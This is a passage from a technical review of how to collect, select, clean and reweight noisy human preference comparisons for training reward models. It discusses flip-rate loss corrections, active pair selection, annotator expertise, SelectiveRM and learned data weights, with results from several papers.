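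Randomly flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the correlation ρ by (1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of 0.25, ρ falls from 0.1 to 0.025, and ten noisy pairs from one prompt are worth 8.2 noisy pairs from separate prompts. Concentrating labels on a few prompts wastes less when the labels are noisy. Spreading them across more prompts still has a further advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because the training data is more likely to cover the features that matter there.

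The closest recent test at a fixed budget is *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), which studies models that find relevant passages for a search query. It compares labelling one relevant passage for every query, two for half the queries, three for a third, and four for a quarter. The quality of the top results fell as the labels covered fewer queries. The test queries apparently came from the same collection as the training queries, so this isn't evidence about prompt shift, and finding a relevant passage is a different task from ranking two responses. An equivalent experiment on reward models would hold the number of comparisons fixed, vary the number of prompts, and test on prompts from another source.

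For test sets, more responses per prompt can be worth the cost. In simulations with equal annotation budgets, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that test accuracy better predicted the results of best-of-N sampling, which picks one response from many, when each prompt had more responses. The benefit shrank quickly when the budget was small and was not clear for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

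Another option is to compare responses to different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons between responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But the labels came from a gold reward model, which scores every response on the same scale. People may find these comparisons much harder, for example when judging whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax.

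### Easy pairs or hard pairs

Two responses can be hard to choose between because they are nearly identical, in which case the label contains little information. The choice can also be hard because one response is more complete and the other is more accurate. A label for such a pair is useful because it helps show how much completeness annotators will give up for accuracy.

When two responses differ in only one feature, the most informative pairs are those where one response is fairly clearly better. Annotators choose almost at random when the difference is tiny, and their choice is predictable when it is huge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label gives the most information about the feature's weight when annotators would choose the better response about 92% of the time. If 25% of labels are then flipped at random, the most informative pairs are slightly closer, with an 84% preference before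 the flips.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for training on clear pairs. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, sorted the training pairs by the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, and trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained policies against these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

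| Policy | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best subset of clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

For each method, the table uses the subset size that scored best on the test itself, which inflates the results for both kinds of subset. But clear pairs also beat random subsets at nearly every size.

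The theoretical argument for this result is weaker. Lin and colleagues note that training treats each recorded choice as certain, even though annotators might make that choice only with probability p. For a pair with score difference Δ, they measure the mismatch in the loss by (1 − p)²Δ². They average the two factors separately and conclude that the mismatch is smallest when preferences are strong and similar across pairs. But p depends on Δ. If p = σ(Δ), the mismatch is zero for an exact tie, largest when Δ is about 1.3, and smaller again for clearer pairs, so it is not a reason to discard the closest pairs.

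They also calculate that estimating the preference probability of one uncertain pair to within 10 percentage points would take 28 to 97 labels, depending on the probability and the confidence required. A reward model doesn't need that precision on any single pair, because it learns from many similar ones.

Filtering probably helped partly by removing wrong labels. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample of 512 pairs, it agreed with fewer than half of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences, and with 83% in the fifth with the largest. The filter may also have changed the scale of the rewards. The new reward models were about as accurate as before on held-out pairs, but their score differences were larger. Larger differences effectively weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so some of the gain could come from stronger optimisation.

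The test prompts came from HH-RLHF, like the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't test prompt shift. One objection to training only on easy pairs is that the reward model may learn to separate helpful answers from useless ones but have little basis for choosing between two good answers, which best-of-N sampling requires. The results give this objection some support, because performance fell when too few pairs were kept. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference. The method also saves no labels, since it needs a reward model trained on the full dataset to decide which pairs to discard.

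Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the opposite case. Once the developer is confident which response in a pair is better, they argue, further labels on similar pairs are wasted. Their method picks the pair for which

(margin of error on the reward difference) − (size of the estimated difference)

is largest. For example, suppose a reward depends on 100 features, 99 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.1, and each pair differs in one of them. A method that tries to measure every weight equally well needs on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get all the signs right. Theirs needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, because it soon stops asking about the large weights. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

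This guarantee covers a known pool of pairs and assumes that the features can represent the true reward. Zhao and Jun also report better results in best-of-N sampling, but they tested on held-out HH-RLHF prompts, so neither the proof nor the test involves a prompt shift.

Developers can also put more effort into making each pair. When human labels are scarce, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends finding the best of N candidate responses and using it in a comparison. When labels are cheap, it recommends a smaller N and more pairs. Finding the best of eight candidates takes seven comparisons, although the paper states that it takes at most log₂N, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. If people make these comparisons, they also use up part of the labelling budget.

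### Can a reward model choose which pairs to label?

In active selection, a model trained on the labels collected so far helps choose the next pairs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this. They had 30 language models each respond to every UltraFeedback prompt. Each method picked one pair of responses per prompt, and a large language model usually supplied the label. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set of pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2.

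| How the method picks a pair | Responses judged per prompt | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 56.8% |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 58.7% |
| Two responses that could each be the best (DTS) | 2 | 51.4% |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 62.9% |
| One likely good and one likely bad response (DRTS) | 2 | 60.2% |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge (MaxMin) | 30 | 60.8% |
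| Always the same large and small Qwen models (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 39.0% |

Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the most uncertain pair did about as well as choosing at random, treating differences of less than 2 points as insignificant. Comparing two strong responses did worse. Choosing pairs with large differences between the responses worked best, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' results.

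DeltaQwen shows that a large difference in quality between responses is not enough to train a good reward model. Each of its pairs contrasts a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's response is assumed to be better. These pairs produced good policies with DPO but the worst reward model in the table. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. The reward model may have learned to recognise the style of one language model, much as the reward models trained on PRISM did.

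This is the most relevant of these active-selection experiments for generalisation, because its test prompts came from a different source than its training prompts. But RewardBench 2 mostly contrasts one good response with several bad ones, so the result may not carry over to choosing between two good responses. Using simulated labels, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted differences worked better for training policies.

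Active selection modestly reduced the number of pairs needed to train reward models. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match a full dataset of about 60,000, whereas policies did well with 5,000 to 10,000. On prompts from an earlier Skywork dataset, the original curated pairs produced better reward models than the actively selected ones.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found even less benefit for policies trained with DPO on their own latest responses. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then response pairs with large differences in implicit reward. It did not consistently raise win rates over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. But it did prevent some training runs from collapsing. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with one of the judges, accuracy on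 general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and hardly changed with selected ones. The preference tests used the same kinds of data as training, so they do not measure the effect of a prompt shift.

### General or specialist annotators

More careful annotators can be worth a much higher price. For near-ties, a label from someone who errs 10% of the time is worth about 2.6 times as much as one from someone who errs 25% of the time. Specialists may be worth even more if general annotators share a misconception.

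*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected labels from three to five annotators for each pair. Annotators stated how strongly they preferred one response, with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and averaged them. They discarded pairs whose three labels still differed by more than two points or whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

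Much of that increase would occur even if the labels were no more accurate. If five people toss coins, at least three will get the same result, so keeping the three most similar tosses always produces perfect agreement. The final kappa shows that the remaining labels are consistent, not that they are correct.

The dataset also required more labels than its size suggests. The researchers appear to have started with about 10,100 pairs and so paid for roughly 30,000 to 50,000 labels, or four to seven for each pair they kept. With that many labels, they could have labelled at least 30,000 pairs once each. They did not compare the two approaches, so the results don't show that repeated labels were the better use of the money.

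A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on these preferences and on ratings of the same responses still scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. According to the paper, Llama 3 models of the same size scored no more than 60% on the benchmark's hard chat questions after training on HH-RLHF, but above 80% after training on the HelpSteer2 ratings. RewardBench's prompts come from other sources, so this is some evidence that reward models generalise better from HelpSteer2, a much smaller dataset. However, HH-RLHF's responses are also older and weaker, which could explain part of the gap.

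Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), relied more on specialists. More than 6,400 annotators labelled 40,476 pairs. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results that the paper cites. The test prompts were new but not necessarily unfamiliar, because both benchmarks cover kinds of task similar to those in the training data.

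It is unclear how much the specialists contributed, because the dataset also had more pairs, longer conversations and a wider range of tasks than HelpSteer2-Preference. A cleaner test would be to train one reward model on specialists' labels and another on general annotators' labels for the same pairs. MultiPref would allow this, because each pair has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers.

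Giving annotators better tools may be cheaper than hiring specialists. In Skywork's experiment, the same annotators produced more useful labels when they had search engines and AI assistants. HelpSteer3-Preference encouraged annotators to search the web but prohibited AI tools, which could have introduced a model's biases into the labels.

### When to collect from the current policy

A reward model can become outdated as the policy and its users change. Nie and colleagues collected comparisons in successive batches while Meta deployed new versions of its chat characters. Each reward model in the table was trained on all the data collected up to its date. The columns show its accuracy on conversations from each batch, which annotators judged afterwards.

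| Last batch in training | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Adding October data to the training set raised accuracy on the October batch by 14.9 points, while adding all three later batches raised accuracy on the September batch by only 1.7 points. Fresh data therefore helped far more than extra data in general. The September model did even worse on conversations that annotators held themselves, where its accuracy fell from 60.8% on the September batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on later batches, about the same as guessing.

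The prompts shifted in these tests, but the policies that wrote the responses and the annotation questions also changed during the project. Some of the 14.9 points may come from learning the latest instructions rather than patterns in the latest policy's responses. Having several annotators relabel old pairs under the new instructions would help separate the two effects.

Collecting new comparisons between updates does not prevent overoptimisation within an update. In version 12 of the chat model, the new version's responses won 70.7% of comparisons under a reward model based on user conversations, but only 43.7% under one based on internal conversations. One measure of user engagement then fell by 2.9% and another barely changed. Nie and colleagues have since aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning.

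A developer who expects several policy updates has reason to save part of the labelling budget for each one. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* recommends spending more of the budget in the early rounds, but its simulated annotators kept the same preferences throughout. In a product whose users and guidelines change, labels bought early can become much less useful within a month.

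## What can be done with noisy comparisons already collected?

Developers who can't buy better labels can relabel or delete suspicious pairs, correct the loss for an estimated flip rate, leave out labels that conflict with those of similar responses, or give more weight to comparisons that improve results on a target domain. Most of these methods work best on random mistakes, and only the last uses any information about prompts from that domain.

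### Flipping, softening and deleting labels

A reward model trained on noisy comparisons can help find their errors, because it learns the pattern that most labels share. Wang and colleagues define a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over their ten HH-RLHF reward models. It is negative when the models, on average, disagree with the label.

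The researchers sorted the training pairs by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two weakest tenths ranked fewer than half of the validation pairs correctly. Those trained on the next two tenths ranked about half correctly, and those trained on the other six did much better. After the researchers reversed the labels in the two weakest tenths, those pairs were about as useful as ordinary ones.

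This is good evidence that the weakest labels contradict the rest, but weaker evidence that they are wrong, because the validation labels came from the same annotators. If most annotators had favoured long responses, reversing the labels of those who didn't would also have raised validation accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of using preference strength, μ. Flipping reverses the labels with the lowest values, such as the bottom 10%. Soft labels replace each recorded choice with the probability σ(μ), which gives the loss

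−σ(μ) log σ(Δ) − (1 − σ(μ)) log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the new model's score difference in favour of the recorded choice. This loss is lowest when Δ equals μ, so the new model learns to reproduce the average of the ten old ones. The response "That's a tough one", which an annotator preferred to a paragraph of study advice, has a strength of −5.86 and a soft label of 0.3%. The near-tie about a running routine has a strength of 0.0027 and a soft label of 50%.

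An adaptive margin instead changes the loss to −log σ(Δ − μ), which separates the scores further when the preference is strong. The published formula has μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so the form given here is presumably the intended one.

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed version of the work, tests the policies trained with each method. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. The table gives wins and losses on 100 prompts, and the rest were ties.

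| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries, in-domain | Summaries, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 49–36 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 52–34 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Only the last column reports a test under distribution shift. All four methods led in that test, but with 100 prompts, only the lead for soft labels is clearly larger than chance would explain. The test also measures the finished policy, so it doesn't show whether the reward model ranked unfamiliar summaries more accurately.

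At its peak, the ordinary reward model matched the original validation labels better than the models trained with flipped or soft labels did, but it had no such advantage on labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the noise. A developer who compared the models on the original labels could therefore have rejected the methods that worked.

For response shift, Wang and colleagues also developed MetaRM, which uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. Before each training step, it temporarily adjusts the reward model so that its scores for these responses are further apart. It then uses the adjusted model to compute an update from the old comparisons, and applies that update to the original model. This favours comparisons that also help to separate the new responses, but the method does not check that the reward model ranks those responses correctly. On helpfulness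 prompts, the resulting policy beat one from ordinary reinforcement learning 65 times out of 100 and lost 5 times. However, this comparison used the best of several rounds, and performance had started to fall by the fourth.

The data can also be filtered with a reward model trained on other data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues did this for five public DPO datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025). An existing reward model scored both responses in each pair, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice on only 70–80% of pairs.

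Deleting every pair on which the reward model and the label disagree would be a mistake. Suppose the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly, 14% of labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. The model and the labels would then agree on about 75% of pairs, and about half of the labels on the remaining pairs would be correct.

Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by prompt quality or reward alone was not enough. They combined several signals to select UltraMix, a mixture of all five datasets. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best single dataset, TuluDPO, and gave better results on key benchmarks. They trained policies with DPO, so the gain may not carry over to explicit reward models.

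Their results also show that clean labels can't make up for narrow coverage. The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer contradicted labels than the others. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on it raised the score on a coding benchmark from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered the score on a science reasoning benchmark from 55.0 to 45.1. The policy's average over 14 benchmarks was 50.2, compared with 50.1 before DPO and 54.0 with TuluDPO.

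### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If flips are random and their rate is known, a developer can keep every label and change the loss instead. Let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the loss on the label that an annotator intended, so that a flip changes it to ℓ(−Δ). We want a corrected loss, L, whose average over possible flips equals the loss on the intended label. This must hold whichever response the annotator intended to choose:

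(1 − ε)L(Δ) + εL(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ)

(1 − ε)L(−Δ) + εL(Δ) = ℓ(−Δ)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−Δ). The remaining factor is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so

L(Δ) = ((1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, so with enough data it leads to the same reward model as labels without flips. Suppose the reward model scores the intended choice 0.8 higher. The ordinary loss is 0.37 without a flip and 1.17 with one. At a flip rate of 0.25, the corrected losses are −0.03 and 1.57. Their average, weighted 75 to 25, is 0.37, the ordinary loss on the intended label.

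The correction makes the loss more variable. A flip changes the ordinary loss by Δ and the corrected loss by Δ/(1 − 2ε), so the variance caused by flips is 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large. Flips increase the number of labels needed for near-ties by the same factor. The correction undoes the shrinkage of the scores but can't recover the information lost to flips.

Correcting for label flips does little for ranking on new prompts. For near-ties at a flip rate of 0.25, the correction doubles both the estimated reward difference and its random error, so the chance of a wrong ranking stays about the same. The correction does help when responses are linked only indirectly and the shrunken differences between them don't add up. In the earlier example with responses W, X, Y and Z, it would restore the true differences and put W back above X.

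Memorisation is a greater danger with this loss than with the ordinary one. For the logistic loss, ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, so the corrected loss simplifies to

L(Δ) = ℓ(Δ) − εΔ / (1 − 2ε)

This loss has no lower limit, so a network that can fit each pair separately can keep reducing it by raising the score of every recorded choice, right or wrong. A safer version includes the flip rate ε in the model's predicted probability and uses the loss −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)), where Δ is the recorded choice's score minus the alternative's. This loss can't fall below −log(1 − ε). It also largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. If the model scores the recorded choice 4 points lower than the alternative, the gradient with respect to Δ has a magnitude of 0.98 under the ordinary loss and 0.03 under this version with a flip rate of 0.25.

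Both versions depend on the flip rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.15 but the developer assumes 0.25. If careful annotators would prefer one response 80% of the time, the corrected loss fits a preference of 92%. If they would prefer it more than 86% of the time, the loss has no minimum and the score difference grows without limit. Assuming too low a rate is safer because it only leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected.

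A correct average error rate isn't enough if the rate varies across comparisons. In the earlier example, annotators never err on sums and guess on poems, which gives an average rate of 0.25. Correcting for that average doesn't help with the poems and makes the model far too confident about the sums. The correction can also magnify a bias. If annotators reverse 40% of labels when the better response is shorter and 10% when it is longer, correcting for the average rate roughly doubles every difference in the reward model's scores, including its preference for length.

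### Leaving out labels that conflict with similar examples

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, an optimal-transport method meant for noise that varies from one example to another. It assumes that similar responses deserve similar labels and leaves out labels that break this pattern, without estimating a flip rate for each example.

The method works on ratings of single responses, such as good or bad. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector z. The cost of matching the recorded label r of example i with the predicted score s of example j is

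cost(i, j) = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, sⱼ)

A match between two examples has a small discrepancy when the examples are similar and the prediction for one fits the label of the other. Optimal transport finds the set of matches with the smallest total discrepancy. It usually has to match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of them, and training then reduces the loss on those matches. For example, if annotators rated nine similar recipes as good and one as bad, any match for the bad rating would have a large discrepancy, so with κ = 0.9 the method would probably leave it out.

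Pan and colleagues prove that the error against the true labels is at most the matching cost plus a term for the noise among the examples the method kept. This result applies only to those examples, so it doesn't limit the error on the kinds of response the method left out.

The experiments used three datasets with deliberately flipped labels and small networks trained on vectors from an existing reward model. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels. F-correction applies estimated flip rates to the model's predictions when computing the loss.

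| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best other method (ILDE) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM reduced the error by 11% to 36%, and F-correction reduced it by 3% to 7%. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.062 for a version that could leave labels out but ignored similarity between examples, and 0.072 for a version that used similarity but had to match every label.

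These tests use examples from the training datasets, so they involve no prompt shift. Pan and colleagues came closest to a shifted test when they trained policies against reward models fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF, then measured the policies' safety on three other benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SelectiveRM raised the safety scores from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. The gains with Llama 2 were mostly smaller.

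Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if noise looks like a consistent pattern. A shared preference for length is that kind of noise. If annotators generally overrate long answers, each overrated answer has a label that fits those of its neighbours, and the method will keep the label.

### Weighting comparisons towards a target domain

If the developer has some labelled comparisons from the new domain, they can measure which of the old comparisons help there. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, published in October 2026, gives each training comparison a weight in the loss and learns the weights from a small target set. All its authors work with Hiddenweights or with Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena and supplied the training votes. Arena has an interest in showing that its votes are useful, so independent replication would be valuable.

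Every weight starts at 1. The researchers train a reward model for part of a run, measure its loss on the target set, and calculate how that loss would have changed if each weight had been slightly different. They then adjust the weights and continue:

new w = max(0, old w − η × ∂(target loss)/∂w)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. To see what the derivative measures, consider a single step of gradient descent with learning rate a. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on comparison i and g_target the gradient of the target loss after the step. Then

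∂(target loss)/∂wᵢ = −a(g_target · gᵢ)

A comparison gains weight if training on it also reduces the target loss. It loses weight if, for example, training on it makes the model reward length when the target labels do not favour length. Differentiating through a single training step misses effects that build up over time, so the researchers usually differentiate through 5–10% of a training run at once, which worked better in their tests.

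The main experiment under distribution shift used a 500-million-parameter Qwen model trained on 155,577 votes from Arena users. The target set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or according to mathematical correctness. Another 6,796 comparisons formed the test set. The alternative methods estimate how much each vote helps on the target set, then delete the least helpful votes.

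| Training method | Loss on held-out STEM pairs |
|---|---|
| All votes, equal weights | About 0.68 |
| Best 90% according to TracIn | 0.643 |
| Best 90% according to influence functions | 0.627 |
| Best 90% according to TRAK | 0.619 |
| All votes, learned weights | 0.578 |

Learned weights reduced the loss by about 15% compared with equal weights, to 0.578. The equal-weights loss was very poor, close to the 0.693 that a model would get by giving each response a 50% chance of being better. A calibrated model that was about 74% confident in every ranking would have a loss of 0.578. Some of the gain may come from better calibration rather than more accurate rankings.

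The model with learned weights also used 6,796 target labels that the model with equal weights did not. In a fairer comparison, the researchers started with 33,000 Arena votes and a fixed number of STEM pairs. They either added all the STEM pairs to the training data, used them all to learn weights, or used 250 to learn weights and trained on the rest. The third approach gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM pairs tested. A small target set can therefore help more when it is used to choose weights than when it is added to the training data.

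They also mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes. When all votes had equal weight, adding the flagged ones could make the reward model worse, especially when there were few ordinary votes. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the weights of the flagged votes fell during training.

Labels from an AI model gave a similar result. Gemini 3 Flash relabelled Arena pairs and agreed with the human choice on 68% of them. Adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone when all labels had equal weight. With learned weights, which discounted the harmful labels, the mixture did better than either source alone.

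The main results for flagged votes and AI labels don't involve a prompt shift. Their target and test pairs use specialised prompts from the same Arena site, with 3,000 pairs for learning the weights and 547 for testing. The weights can also overfit a target set of this size. When the researchers learned a separate weight for each of the 155,577 votes, the loss on the specialised test pairs fell at first and then rose.

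A simple rule with only 4,609 parameters, which predicts each weight from the text, worked about as well. The researchers trained such a rule on 45,000 Arena votes and 5,000 STEM pairs, then applied it to the full set of votes, most of which they had not used in training. The rule improved reward models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, even though they had trained it using the 500-million-parameter model.

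Another experiment tested response shift. The researchers chose weights so that the reward model's average scores would rank chatbots in the same order as users did, then tested the model on chatbots they had not used to choose the weights. Over nine tests, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.95 with learned ones. A model could do well on this test while still misranking many individual pairs of responses, because the test only compares chatbots' average scores.

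The paper also proves that a target set can remove systematic noise in a simplified linear model. Half of the training labels contain an error of size δ that follows an irrelevant feature. If a developer trains on all the labels and then fine-tunes on m target examples, the error stays above

(δ² / 2π) × (λ / (λ + m))²

however many noisy labels there are. Here λ measures how strongly the model's many weak features restrain its weights. Choosing the subset with the lowest target loss brings the error to zero as the noisy dataset grows, even with only four target examples. But the proof assumes that the developer can search every possible subset of a given size, and that predictions depend on only two weights, so four is not a realistic number for a language model.

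Learned weights adapt a reward model to a domain from which the developer already has labels, so they don't solve the problem of prompts that nobody anticipated. In one case of the simplified model, a selection of data that removes the error on one target domain does no better on another than using all the data.

### What each treatment requires

Only the methods that select or weight data for a target need labels from the new domain.

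| Treatment | Clean or target-domain labels needed for training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping or soft labels | None | Several reward models trained on the same data (Wang and colleagues used ten) |
| Filtering with another reward model | None | A reward model with different training data |
| Corrected loss | About 400 ordinary pairs labelled twice | The same flip rate on every pair |
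| SelectiveRM | None | An estimate of the share of wrong labels, to set κ |
| Learned weights | 250 to 6,796 target pairs, plus 100 to decide when to stop | Differentiation through training |

The figure of 400 comes from the formula that converts agreement into a flip rate. If the true rate is 0.25, agreement on 400 pairs gives an estimate usually within 5 percentage points of it. SelectiveRM works best when κ is close to the share of correct labels, so choosing κ requires a similar estimate.

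A developer also needs trustworthy test labels to tell whether any of these treatments worked. As the results on HH-RLHF show, a reward model that has fitted the noise can score higher on a noisy validation set than one that has not.

### Minority views and rare prompts

The main objection to cleaning preference data is that a filter trained on the data may treat any unusual label as an error. Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a thorough one. An ensemble will learn that the short answer is better, and flipping or deleting every label that disagrees will make the labels unanimous. Ordinary training would have learned a score difference of about 0.85. After cleaning, the labels no longer limit the difference, and a policy trained on them has a stronger incentive to ignore the minority.

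Such a filter may also flag some groups' labels more often than others'. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on Community Alignment were much less accurate at predicting unseen choices by users with no more than a secondary education. A filter built from those models would probably flag more of these users' labels, whether or not they were mistakes.

Rare prompts are at risk for a different reason. A reward model has few of them to learn from, so its predictions often conflict with their labels. SelectiveRM can match a rare example's label with the prediction for that example, but if the prediction is wrong, there may be no similar example whose prediction would match the label instead. The method may then leave the label out, and the model never learns from it.

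Filtering can seriously reduce coverage even when it removes few pairs. In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons, only 100 pairs showed whether citing a source made an answer better. If a filter removed 60 of them at random, the chance of learning the wrong preference would rise from 16% to 26%, but the held-out score would barely change.

The selection methods tested on Arena votes provide some evidence of this kind of distortion. Users had preferred the shorter response in 40% of all pairs, but in 81% of the 10% of pairs that TracIn rated most useful. The paper's main text describes a skew towards longer responses, but the counts in its appendix show the opposite. A reward model trained on the selected pairs had a STEM loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. The skew may not be the main cause, because the researchers repeated these pairs ten times to keep training the same length, which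 makes memorisation easier.

One reply to the objection is to soften labels instead of deleting them. If an ensemble predicts that 70% of users prefer one response, a soft label of 0.7 keeps the other 30% represented in the data. This works only if the ensemble is calibrated, and it doesn't record which users hold which view. It also doesn't correct a bias that all ten reward models share because they learned from the same labels.

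A developer can also use the filter to choose pairs for people to check, as Skywork did when it had annotators guide its cleaning. Collecting several labels on a flagged pair can help distinguish a mistake, which most other annotators won't repeat, from real disagreement. Counting the pairs the filter removes by topic, length and annotator group would reveal some distortions before training.

Learned weights are another safeguard, because they depend on whether a comparison improves results on the target set, not on whether it agrees with most of the training data. But the weights then depend on whose preferences the target set includes. In a random sample of 250 target pairs, a group that makes up 2% of users would supply about five.
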